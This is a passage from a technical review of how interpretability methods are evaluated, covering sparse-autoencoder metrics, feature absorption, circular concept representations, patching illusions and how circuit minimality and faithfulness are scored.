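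The measure also depends only on the dictionary's shape, not on the model. Random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so a random dictionary would get an excellent, low score. The measure can help choose among SAEs of one design trained on the same model, but a low score doesn't show that a dictionary is faithful.

The probing results therefore matter as independent evidence. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) also found that SAEs with a higher L0 made better probes, using 113 datasets and a larger model, Gemma-2-9B. The number of latents in the dictionary mattered little. However, probing may not penalise a high L0 enough. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* points out that a probe learns its own threshold for each latent, so it doesn't penalise a latent for firing too often. Good probes also don't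 require an SAE, since simple classifiers trained on the raw activations did better on average than those using latents in the experiments by Kantamneni and colleagues.

### Features absorbed by narrower ones

Mixing reduces the error at a fixed L0. Feature absorption reduces L0 without changing the error. It occurs when one feature implies another, for example when "this is the word *short*" implies "this word starts with S".

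A correct dictionary would activate two latents for "short", one for the word and one for the initial letter. An SAE can activate just one by adding the "starts with S" direction to its latent for "short" and leaving the "starts with S" latent inactive on that word. The reconstruction is just as good, but the "starts with S" latent now has an exception that nobody would guess from its other activations.

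Chanin and colleagues reproduced this by changing their four-feature model so that the second feature appeared only when the first did. The first feature was present on 25% of inputs and each of the others on 5%. The correct dictionary has an L0 of 0.25 + 3 × 0.05 = 0.40. With absorption, the first latent stays off whenever the second is on, so L0 falls to 0.35 with no loss of accuracy. The SAE learned the version with absorption, which on the plot would lie directly to the left of the correct dictionary and so look strictly better.

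The same thing happens in real SAEs. One SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection trained on Google's Gemma models, has a latent that seems to detect words starting with S. It doesn't fire on "short", but a latent specific to that word does. To test whether the specific latent supplied the missing letter, Chanin and colleagues asked the model for the first letter of "short" and ablated latents one at a time. Ablating the "short" latent had by far the largest effect, but the effect was no longer significant if they first removed the "starts with S" direction from that latent. So the model was getting the initial letter from the "short" latent.

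Absorption appeared in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing L0 or the dictionary size wasn't enough to prevent it. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use a latent as a detector. For example, a latent that seems to track deceptive behaviour might fail to activate in the cases that have a more specific latent of their own.

The experiments with initial letters also make it harder to say which L0 is right. At a low L0, the latents for initial letters were usually correct when they fired but missed many words, while at a high L0 they fired on more of the right words but also on wrong ones. The best balance was at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second, well below the 200 suggested by *Sparse but Wrong*. One reason may be that this test penalises false alarms, while probes can learn to ignore them. Chanin and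 colleagues caution against inferring an optimal L0 from these results, since the best value varied from letter to letter.

### Latents that are active much of the time

Some information is relevant to almost every word. For instance, a model that predicts full stops needs to track how far into the sentence it is. A latent for such information adds a lot to L0, the average number of latents active on each word. If it is active on 40% of words, it adds 0.4, as much as 400 latents that are each active on one word in a thousand.

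Trained SAEs contain many such dense latents, even though training discourages them. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* tested whether they come from the training procedure or from the model. The researchers trained a new SAE on activations from layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B after removing the directions covered by an existing SAE's dense latents, and it learned almost no dense latents. When the researchers instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents, dense latents reappeared. So the density comes from something in the model's activations.

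Some of these latents have recognisable functions. Some track the distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text, some distinguish nouns, verbs and other content words from function words, and others raise the probability of all next words starting with a certain letter. Ablating one pair changed how uncertain the model was about the next word. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) had already found that the two densest latents in SAEs for one layer of GPT-2 small were always the same. One grew stronger towards the end of the text and was active about 40% of the time, and the other grew stronger towards the beginning and was active about 35% of the time. Both seemed to be active less often than they should have been, probably because of the limit on active latents.

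But the Gemma study could explain fewer than half of the dense latents, and suggests that some may be noisy combinations of sparse features. It also found that dense latents tend to form pairs pointing in opposite directions, and suggests that each pair represents a single quantity that can be positive or negative. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* conjectures that such pairs are a symptom of failed optimisation, with one latent cancelling errors in the other. Not all dense latents are therefore worth keeping, but a penalty that removes them for being dense would also remove real features.

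The two-feature example shows how far a preference for sparsity can distort the description of common features. Each feature is present on 75% of inputs. If the SAE has a bias, it can store $f_1 + f_2$ in the bias and use its two latents to subtract whichever feature is missing. The error is then zero and L0 is 0.5, compared with 1.5 for the true dictionary. This solution is clearly better on the plot, although its latents represent the absence of features.

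### How SAEBench scores change with L0

*SAEBench* covers more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, with L0 ranging from 20 to 1,000. Its scores favour different values of L0:

| Score | What it measures | Best L0 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the language model predicts text when it uses the SAE's reconstruction | High |
| Automatic interpretability | How well a written description predicts when a latent is active | Often low |
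| Absorption | How often narrower latents take over a general feature | High |
| RAVEL | Whether changing latents can alter one fact about something, such as a city's country, and leave its other attributes alone | Above 400 |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether removing the latents for one class damages only that class | Above 400 |
| Sparse probing | Whether a few latents are enough to recognise a labelled concept | Sometimes moderate |
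| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether removing a few latents corrects a biased classifier | Sometimes moderate |

*SAEBench* suggests an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise and recommends comparing SAEs at several values of L0, since an apparent improvement may be due only to a difference in sparsity.

SAEs with different L0 also contain different information about the model, so these trends do not show that each score favours a particular shape. A low L0 causes absorption, for example, so a score that measures absorption should penalise a low L0. But because the trends go in different directions, a researcher can change which of two SAEs looks better by choosing another score.

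Some of the scores are also unreliable. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* found that TPP declined as SAEs were trained for longer, at all but its smallest settings, so the higher TPP scores of SAEs with a high L0 are weak evidence of quality. On artificial data with known features, SCR ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. None of the scores distinguished between SAEs as clearly and consistently as reconstruction error did. This helps to explain why researchers keep using the plot, even though reconstruction error may be the wrong thing to measure.

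A dictionary can look worse on the plot yet score better on other tests, as Matryoshka SAEs do. A Matryoshka SAE trains smaller dictionaries nested inside a larger one, so the general latents must reconstruct the input without the specific ones. It had a larger reconstruction error than the TopK and BatchTopK designs at the same L0, but in the usual range of L0 it came first on five of the eight *SAEBench* scores, including absorption. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) found the same pattern on artificial data, where Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed poorly but matched the planted features best.

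Other benchmarks build the preference for sparsity into the score. *CE-Bench* (2025) sums two measures of interpretability and applies a penalty of $\alpha$ times a measure of sparsity. It chooses $\alpha$ to maximise agreement with existing benchmarks. If those benchmarks favour a certain level of sparsity for the wrong reasons, *CE-Bench* will inherit the error, and its agreement with them won't be independent confirmation.

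### Scoring a latent by one sentence

Automatic interpretability scores are meant to measure whether a latent has a meaning people can understand. A language model reads passages that activate the latent and writes a short description of what they have in common. A language model then uses the description to predict the latent's activity on new passages, and the accuracy of its predictions is the latent's score. In simulation, the model predicts the latent's activation on every word. In detection, it predicts only whether the latent is active anywhere in the passage. In fuzzing, it judges whether marked words fit the description.

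A low score can mean that the latent is meaningless, that the first model wrote a bad description, or that the latent's meaning can't be stated in one sentence. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) object to the assumption that every interpretable latent has a meaning one can state briefly.

Some of the dense latents in Gemma 2 2B may be examples, since they seem to track whichever topic is current. In one text, a pair of them separated facts about casinos from a search for a buyer; in another, the same pair separated healthcare from a press conference. The researchers increased the activity of such latents and asked a language model whether the resulting text resembled passages on which the latents had been active. The answer was unclear in only 2 to 5% of cases when the passages came from the same text, but in 53 to 80% when they came from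 other texts. The researchers can't rule out that these latents have a general meaning nobody has recognised. But if the latents follow the current topic, no description of one topic would predict their activity in other texts.

The scores are also too high for latents with absorbed features. For example, the latent that fires on words starting with S, but not on "short", can be described as "words starting with S". This description correctly predicts all the passages where the latent is active. Only inactive passages could reveal the exception, and "short" will rarely be the only S-word in a randomly chosen passage. The specific latent for "short" is easy to describe. Both latents can therefore score well, even though the general one misses "short". This may partly explain why a low L0, which encourages absorption, often improves the score.

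The choice of test passages can also distort scores. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing tests stored on the website Neuronpedia for 500 latents of a GPT-2 small SAE. The passages that activated a latent were 17 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and in 91% of them the strongest activation was on the middle token. A rule that answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked, without using the description, had an accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the software, and when the marks on inactive passages were placed at random instead, the rule scored 0.880 and its advantage was no longer clear.

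Chen found little sign that the language models had used this shortcut, and some descriptions clearly contain information. On passages cut at random positions, which remove the shortcut, one scoring model's predictions correlated at 0.331 with the latents' real activity when it used the right descriptions, and at 0.013 when the descriptions were shuffled among the latents. The *SAEBench* version of the test doesn't mark words, so it doesn't have this problem. But a score of 0.84 on the Neuronpedia test is hard to interpret when a rule that ignores the description can do better.

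*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that, in image models, the standard automatic interpretability metrics for SAEs did not correlate with one another or with a score based on written captions. A user study confirmed that the caption score reflects how good people find the explanations, so it measures their plausibility.

### Finding the intruder

Paulo and Belrose propose a way to score a latent without describing it. They show a person or a language model five short passages. Four activate the latent to a similar degree, and the fifth, the intruder, does not activate it. The active words are highlighted in the four passages, as are a similar number of random words in the intruder. The latent's score is how often the evaluator finds the intruder. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

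People looked for the intruder in tests of 56 latents from SAEs for SmolLM2, a small language model. They found it 65% of the time, or 78% when the passages came from the strongest tenth of activations. A third of the latents scored above 80%, and only one in seven scored below 30%. Scores from Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human scores, so a language model can do most of the scoring. A version that needs less compute, using a small model to measure how similar the passages are, agreed much less well with people.

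Testing whether an evaluator can recognise a latent's pattern without a written description removes the advantage of latents that are easy to put into words. It also prevents a badly written description from lowering the score of a good latent. But the test still depends only on when a latent is active, so it can't show whether the model uses the latent.

It also favours features that are visible in a short excerpt, since each passage is only 32 tokens long. A latent that tracks distance from the start of a document could be perfectly regular and important to the model, but its four passages would have nothing visible in common, because they don't show where in the document they came from.

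## How many dimensions a concept is allowed

Each latent in a sparse autoencoder corresponds to a single direction, and many metrics for these autoencoders evaluate one latent at a time. This suits a concept that the model represents along one direction. If the model represents a concept in a plane, no single latent can describe it fully, and an autoencoder that describes the plane correctly may score badly.

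### Directions, flat subspaces and curves

A concept occupies one direction $v$ if the model represents it by adding a multiple $a v$ to the activations, where $a$ gives the concept's value or strength. It occupies a flat subspace of $k$ dimensions if the model adds $a_1 v_1 + \dots + a_k v_k$ and the $k$ numbers can vary freely. It occupies a curved set, or manifold, if only some combinations of these numbers occur, such as those on a circle. One angle specifies a position on a circle, but the circle lies in a plane, so describing it takes two directions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) treats the single direction as a special case of a manifold.

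Two numbers may describe two separate concepts rather than one two-dimensional concept. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) calls a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of the axes splits it into statistically independent parts, as with the latitude and longitude of a place. A feature is also reducible if it is a mixture of parts that never occur together, as when each breed of dog has its own direction. A full circle is irreducible because its coordinates aren't independent (knowing one narrows the other to two values) and no straight line contains more than two of its points.

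Seven exact points on a circle would fail this definition on a technicality, since a line through two of them contains two sevenths of the inputs. Engels and colleagues therefore measure how reducible a feature is rather than classifying it as reducible or irreducible.

### The days of the week

Suppose a model places the seven days at equal distances around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at angle 0. Their coordinates are:

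| Day | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 |

Both coordinates average zero, and the total variance is 1. The variance along the first coordinate is

$$\frac{1}{7}\sum_{k=0}^{6}\cos^2\!\left(\frac{2\pi k}{7}\right) = \frac{1}{2},$$

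and it is the same along every other direction in the plane. One direction therefore captures half of the variance however carefully a researcher chooses it, and two perpendicular directions capture all of it.

Suppose a test finds the single coordinate that best recognises each day, using one threshold. The first coordinate can isolate Monday, which has the highest value. The second can isolate Wednesday and Saturday, which are at its two ends. Neither can isolate any of the other four days. A classifier that uses both coordinates can recognise all seven, because a straight line can cut off any corner of a heptagon. If we turn the axes by 10 degrees, the single-coordinate test succeeds on four days instead of three, although the plane still contains the same information.

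A test that matches each latent to one known concept has the same problem. Synthetic benchmarks that plant only one-dimensional features can't show how a dictionary handles a two-dimensional one.

### Many latents instead of a plane

Sparsity also counts against the two-dimensional description. An SAE's activations can't be negative, so it needs three directions, 120 degrees apart, to reach every point in the plane. If one of them points at Monday, the other six days each need two active latents, and the average L0 is about 1.9. An SAE with a separate latent for each day has an L0 of 1. Both reconstruct the seven points perfectly, so the seven-latent SAE looks better on the plot of L0 against error. Engels and colleagues argue more generally that the sparsity penalty discourages an SAE from spanning a plane with two latents, so it will probably learn many latents that point in different directions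 within the plane.

SAEs do seem to behave this way. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) trained SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents on an artificial circle and found that covering it with more latents, each active on a shorter arc, slightly reduced the loss. In a large dictionary, this could use up latents that would otherwise represent rarer features.

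Bhalla and colleagues looked for the same effect in Llama-3.1-8B, using five SAE designs. For each curved concept, they added latents one at a time and measured how much of the variance they explained together. The number of latents needed before the explained variance levelled off was well above the dimension of the space containing the curve. For calendar years, many latents responded to the last digit and so were active every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. Someone who looked at only one of the last-digit latents might describe it as a detector for years ending in 7 and not notice that it was part of a number line.

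As Bhalla and colleagues point out, an SAE that reconstructs the activations well must still preserve their geometry, including the curve, but this geometry is visible only in groups of latents. Finding the groups is difficult. Engels and colleagues found circles for days, months and years in GPT-2 by clustering latents that point in similar directions. But when Bhalla and colleagues compared five ways of grouping latents on three known concepts, similarity of direction failed to recover the groups, while statistics on which latents are active together worked better.

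### A plane the model uses

A circle in the activations might have nothing to do with how the model computes. GPT-2 has circles for days and months, but it correctly answered only 8 of 49 questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" Engels and colleagues therefore ran their interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, which answered about 30 of the 49 correctly and did much better on the questions about months.

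They trained a probe to find a plane in which the days formed a circle. They then moved the model's position on the circle to another day's position and replaced everything outside the plane with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire layer with its value from a prompt about the other day. In Mistral, they also tried positions all over the plane, including places where no day lies, and the answer depended mainly on the angle.

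This is good evidence that two dimensions are enough to represent the day of the week in these prompts, but weaker evidence that the model calculates by moving around the circle. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cites later research which found that models can represent a cyclic concept as a circle without using the circle for the computation.

Gupta and colleagues also question whether the circle is continuous. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday, as if position on the circle varied with the time of day. In Llama-3.1-8B, Gupta and colleagues found that clock times shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation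 halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, whereas an equally large move out of the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours.

They also measured how strongly the model's later activations respond to small changes at each point on the circle. The response was weakest at the seven days and stronger between them, which suggests seven separate states. Gupta and colleagues caution that researchers don't yet know whether a weak response reliably marks the states a model uses, and they don't consider the circle spurious. Results for a concept with only seven values also may not apply to continuous ones such as colour.

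This makes the dictionary with seven latents a more plausible description than it seemed. If the model never uses the space between the days, one latent per day accurately lists the model's states but leaves out their order. A smooth ring shows the order, but the arcs between the days may be an artefact of the method, since fitting a closed curve through seven points always produces a ring.

### Alignments that can fit anything

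So far the danger has been a test that allows too few dimensions. A test that allows too much freedom is no better.

Much research on concepts inside language models starts with a hypothesis about the algorithm the model follows. The researcher proposes an intermediate variable, such as which of two names came first in a sentence, and looks for the part of the activations that holds it. To test this, the researcher replaces that part with its value from another input and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Researchers call this patching or an interchange intervention, and the share of correct predictions is the interchange intervention accuracy. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses training to find the part to replace. It usually allows only a rotation of the activations, so it can find the variable only in a flat subspace.

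*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables may be any reversible function, every algorithm that solves a task fits every network that solves it. The proof assumes, among other things, that no two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, and that every output is reachable from every layer. Roughly, a complex enough map can then recover the input from the activations, compute the algorithm's output, and set new activations that make the network produce that output, whatever method the network itself uses.

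The theorem doesn't say that such a map can be learned from limited data, but in practice it often can. Sutter and colleagues used the name-completion task from the circuit study of GPT-2 small. A non-linear map was perfectly accurate even for language models whose weights were still random. A model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map was almost perfectly accurate throughout training. A linear map approached perfect accuracy only once the model was fully trained.

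More complex maps also erased differences between layers. In a small network trained to compare two pairs of vectors, the algorithm's variables were easy to find with linear maps in the first two layers and much harder to find in the third. With non-linear maps, the fit was nearly perfect in all three, so it couldn't show where the network computed the comparison.

These results seem to support allowing only linear maps, but Sutter and colleagues say they cannot justify that intuition formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that they too can learn part of it. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that even linear maps can connect causally unrelated features so that together they imitate the variable the researcher had in mind. In one of its tasks, a more flexible map let the subject's gender control whether a verb was singular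 or plural. Yet pure rotations failed to find meaningful variables in tasks that needed more flexibility. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that critics have called linear maps both too permissive and too restrictive. It reports no known case of a large pretrained language model holding a causal variable non-linearly. The weekday circle isn't such a case, since it lies in a plane and a two-dimensional linear map can find it.

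### A perfect score for random concepts

The same problem affects concept-based explanations of image classifiers. These explanations consist of directions in a layer's activations, each meant to represent something like a wheel or a window, and a weight for how much each direction matters to a class. To measure their faithfulness, a researcher needs a surrogate, a function that turns the concepts into predictions to compare with the classifier's.

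Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, tested the surrogates with explanations whose quality they knew. They used the last layer of a classifier, where the network simply multiplies the activations by a weight vector for each class. Those weight vectors are therefore a perfect explanation. They then replaced the importance weights with random ones, and finally the directions as well. The table shows how often each surrogate's top prediction matched the classifier's, in percent:

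| Explanation | Small trained network | Reconstruction | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 9.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Right directions, random weights | 9.0 | 100 | 97.5 |
| Random directions and weights | 97.6 | 3.3 | 1.3 |

The small trained network, which has about a million adjustable numbers, scored 97.6% on random concepts and 9.0% on the perfect explanation. The first score shows that a flexible surrogate can recover the predictions from meaningless directions. The second is probably due to a failure of training, since the perfect explanation contains everything needed for the predictions. With a different training objective, the network scored about 6% on all three. The reconstruction surrogate rebuilds the activations from the concepts and passes them to the original last layer. It ignores the importance weights, so it can't detect that they are wrong.

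Kumar and Ahuja propose the linear surrogate, which has nothing to train. For class $i$, it multiplies the activation $c_{i,k}$ of each concept by its importance $\alpha_{i,k}$ and adds up the results:

$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_{k} \alpha_{i,k}\, c_{i,k}.$$

They also compare the predicted probabilities for every class. Random weights usually got the top prediction right, but their error on this comparison was 0.86, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. None of the seven published methods they tested was faithful by this measure. The best, an SAE, had an error of 0.20.

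The restriction to linear surrogates doesn't assume the answer here, because the last layer is verifiably linear. Kumar and Ahuja acknowledge that their measure doesn't apply to earlier layers, where the rest of the network is non-linear.

In Kumar and Ahuja's comparison, two methods that represent each concept as a subspace had errors of 0.43 and 0.38, while four methods that find single directions had errors from 0.63 to 0.93. They say that subspaces explain more of the model with the same number of concepts. But five subspaces can span many more dimensions than five directions, so matching only the number of concepts gives subspaces an advantage. A fairer comparison would also match the total number of dimensions.

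### When one direction does more than the whole

Even a single direction found by a linear method can mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives an example with three hidden units. For an input $x$, the units have the values $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is twice the second unit plus the third, so the network returns $x$. The first unit has no effect on the output, and the second is always zero.

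Suppose the network is run on 1 and patched with values from a run on 5. Patching the first two units together changes $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(5, 0, 1)$, and the output stays at 1. Patching only along their diagonal, $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$, gives $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes 5. This single direction appears to carry the input, although patching the whole plane that contains it doesn't change the output. The diagonal patch changes the output because it adds part of the difference in the first unit, which the output ignores, to the second unit, which affects the output but is normally zero.

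Makelov and colleagues argue that this happens in real models. In GPT-2 small, they used DAS to find a direction for the order of the two names inside one layer's MLP, a block of neurons that the circuit study had found unimportant for the task. Patching this direction removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name, while patching the entire MLP strengthened the preference by 8%. At least three quarters of the MLP's dimensions cannot affect its output. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that lay in those dimensions, the effect fell to 13.5%, and they call the original result an illusion.

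Wu, Geiger and colleagues, several of whom developed DAS, reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They apply the same check to the direction of the third unit in the three-unit network, which Makelov and colleagues consider the correct answer. Removing the part of this direction that can't affect the output leaves only 20% of its effect, so it would fail the check too.

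That figure depends on Wu and colleagues not rescaling what remains of the direction to length 1. Without rescaling, the diagonal keeps 40% of its effect, so the supposedly illusory direction does better on the check. If they rescaled, both directions would keep their full effect. Either way, the check can't separate the good direction from the bad one in this network, because the output depends on only one combination of the hidden units. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial here, since rotating the hidden units would swap the two directions' roles. They reply that a real model has separate components, which a rotation of this kind would have to mix.

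The two groups also disagree about the GPT-2 result. Patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues interpret as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a task, so a consistent shift in the model's preference matters even if it rarely changes the answer. Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to a second experiment, on factual recall. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so it may not work for any other facts.

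Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain both sides' numbers without having to decide what counts as an illusion. They prove that if we split a state into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part approximately add up to the effect of patching the whole. In the three-unit network the sum is exact. Patching along the diagonal raises the output by 4, patching along the perpendicular direction in the same plane lowers it by 4, and patching the whole plane has no effect. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts together push the output in the opposite direction, and a training objective that rewards large effects will select such parts.

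The usual DAS objective rewards large effects. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching a single learned direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input. Changing only the objective, so that it aimed to match the effect of replacing the input, brought the result close to that target across fourteen models, which shows that most of the excess had come from the objective.

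A benchmark that ranks explanations by the size of their effect therefore favours a narrow, well-chosen direction over the complete state that contains it. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend using the effect of patching the whole state as the reference. By that standard, the MLP direction's 46.7% is far too high. Makelov and colleagues present a direction in GPT-2's main stream of activations as a success, but its 140.7% is also too high, since patching the whole stream gave 123.6%. An effect above the reference is inflated, but the model may still use the direction.

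### Measuring the dimension

A limit of one dimension is hard to defend when a researcher can raise it and see what changes. For the idealised week, one dimension explains half the variance, two explain all of it, and a third adds nothing, so the researcher can use the data to choose two. Wu and colleagues mention a version of DAS that learns the size of the subspace in a similar way, because even a yes-or-no variable may not fit in one dimension.

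Variance alone doesn't show what the model uses, so the same procedure should be repeated with interventions. The right number of dimensions would be the smallest one that reproduces the effect of patching the whole state, without exceeding it. Engels and colleagues came close to this by comparing a patch of the plane with a patch of the entire layer. They also patched five dimensions, which usually did worse than the plane. But the five-dimensional patch left the rest of the layer unchanged, while the plane's patch replaced the rest with its average, so we can't tell from this comparison whether five dimensions are too many.

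We can't find a limit on the map's complexity this way. More complex maps keep fitting better, even on untrained networks, so the score never levels off at the right complexity. Where the remaining computation is known to be linear, as in the last layer of a classifier, the limit follows from the network. Elsewhere the limit is an assumption, and Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case whether there is reason to believe it.

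Testing on new inputs can at least expose a map that has memorised its examples. A non-linear map that Sutter and colleagues trained on one set of names had low accuracy on another. A researcher could run a similar test on the days of the week by fitting the plane to five days, predicting from the circle where the other two should lie, and checking whether moving the model's activations to those positions produces the right answers. A single direction can't represent the circle, and seven unrelated latents provide no basis for predicting where a left-out day should lie.

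## Circuit size as a measure of quality

A circuit with too few components can miss part of a mechanism, just as a description with too few dimensions can miss part of a concept. Researchers still treat smaller circuits as better. They search for the smallest circuit that reproduces a behaviour, and they compare methods, and sometimes whole models, by how small the circuits are. But a search that rewards smallness can find circuits that produce the right outputs through a different mechanism from the model's.

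### Faithfulness and size

To score a circuit, researchers first choose a number $m$ that captures the behaviour. For the sentence about Mary and John, $m$ could be the model's raw score, or logit, for "Mary" minus its logit for "John". They then ablate everything outside the circuit and measure how much of $m$ is left. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define faithfulness as

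$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $C$ is the circuit, $N$ is the full network and $\varnothing$ is the network with every component ablated. If the full network prefers "Mary" by 4, the circuit prefers her by 3 and the ablated network has no preference, then $f$ is 0.75. A value above 1 means that the circuit shows the behaviour more strongly than the network.

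*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) also uses the removal test, under the name "completeness". Ablating the circuit should lower $m$ to about $m(\varnothing)$. If it doesn't, something outside the circuit can also produce the behaviour.

Which of two circuits is smaller can depend on whether researchers count attention heads, neurons, connections or individual weights. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) compares circuits in a vision transformer, DeiT-B, before and after pruning. The pruned networks' circuits had more nodes on average but 3.1 to 8.7 times fewer weights. However, the pruned networks also had fewer weights in total, and their circuits used a slightly larger share of that total than the circuits in the unpruned network did.

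The size of the circuit found also depends on the ablation method. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) replaces a component's signal with the constant that least harms the model's performance. In the same model, this produced smaller circuits with lower loss than earlier ablation methods did.

The required level of faithfulness also affects comparisons of circuit size. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compares a standard language model with an adversarially trained one on the name-completion task. At 90% faithfulness, the standard model needed 4,000 edges and the adversarially trained model needed 1,000. At 95%, they needed 16,000 and 2,000. The two models tied at 80 to 85%, and at 70% the standard model had the smaller circuit. The paper doesn't count anything below 85% as a circuit, which is reasonable, but a researcher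 who chose a 70% threshold would have reported the opposite result.

### Four meanings of "minimal"

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) distinguishes four senses in which a circuit can be minimal. All four assume a rule that classifies every possible circuit as faithful or unfaithful.

- A faithful circuit is quasi-minimal if it has at least one component whose removal makes it unfaithful.
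- It is locally minimal if removing any single component makes it unfaithful.
- It is subset-minimal if removing any component or group of components makes it unfaithful.
- It is cardinally minimal if no faithful circuit has fewer components.

They illustrate these with a network that has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1. Six components compute the following values:

$$v_1 = x_2, \quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1, \quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2, \quad v_6 = 0.$$

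The symbol $\oplus$ means "exclusive or", which gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The network combines all six values with $\oplus$, and the result always equals $x_2$. A circuit counts as faithful only if it also gives $x_2$ on every input.

| Circuit | Strongest sense in which it is minimal | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| All six components | Quasi-minimal | Removing $v_1$ breaks it, but removing $v_6$ doesn't |
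| $v_1, v_2, v_3$ | Locally minimal | Any single removal breaks it, but removing $v_2$ and $v_3$ together doesn't |
| $v_2, v_4$ | Subset-minimal | Neither works alone, but $v_1$ is a smaller faithful circuit |
| $v_1$ | Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit is smaller |

The circuit $v_1$ reads $x_2$ directly, while the circuit $v_2, v_4$ computes it from $x_1$ and whether the two inputs differ. These are different mechanisms, and the network contains both. Cardinal minimality selects $v_1$ because it has one component instead of two, but its smaller size isn't evidence that the network relies more on $v_1$.

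Most search methods don't guarantee even subset-minimality. A typical method starts with the whole network and removes components one at a time as long as the circuit stays faithful. If it continues until no single component can be removed, the result is locally minimal, but it may still contain a pair of components that cancel each other out. Hadad and colleagues prove that this search reaches a subset-minimal circuit if the faithfulness rule is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Ordinary ablation tests don't have this property when some components counteract others.

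### A circuit that misses the suppression

Suppose a model has four components, and each contributes a fixed amount to the score for the correct answer. Three contribute 1 and the fourth contributes −2, so the total is 1. Ablating a component sets its contribution to 0.

One of the helpful components alone also gives a total of 1. This circuit has no error and no working circuit could be smaller, so any score that combines size with loss will select it. It also passes the other tests. Its faithfulness is 1, it is minimal in all four senses, and it is complete because removing it from the model leaves 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, the same as ablating everything.

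But this circuit leaves out the component with the largest effect. A reader would conclude that a single component produces the answer and the others are irrelevant, when three components promote the answer and a fourth counteracts them. On an input where the fourth component is inactive, the model gives 3 but the circuit still gives 1.

A search is unlikely to correct this. Adding a second helpful component raises the total to 2 and adding a third raises it to 3, so the error grows both times. It returns to zero only when the circuit contains all four components.

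Faithfulness can also worsen as circuits grow in real models. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, measured $|1 - f|$, which they call unfaithfulness, on individual sentences. For one sentence, it rose from 0.267 in a circuit of 31 edges to about 80 in a larger one. They consider such extreme values mostly harmless. The formula for $f$ divides by the strength of the model's own preference for one answer, so when that preference is weak, a small difference in the output produces a very large score.

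Still, a good score at one size can be a coincidence, so Wu and colleagues also report pessimistic unfaithfulness, the worst value among the larger circuits that the same method produces. In the example with four components, a method that adds the helpful ones first has an unfaithfulness of 0 at size one, but its pessimistic unfaithfulness is 2.

### Areas across circuit sizes

Mueller and colleagues avoid choosing a single size or a single faithfulness target. They ask each method for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the network's edges to all of them, and plot faithfulness against size. Two measures summarise the curve:

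$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk,$$

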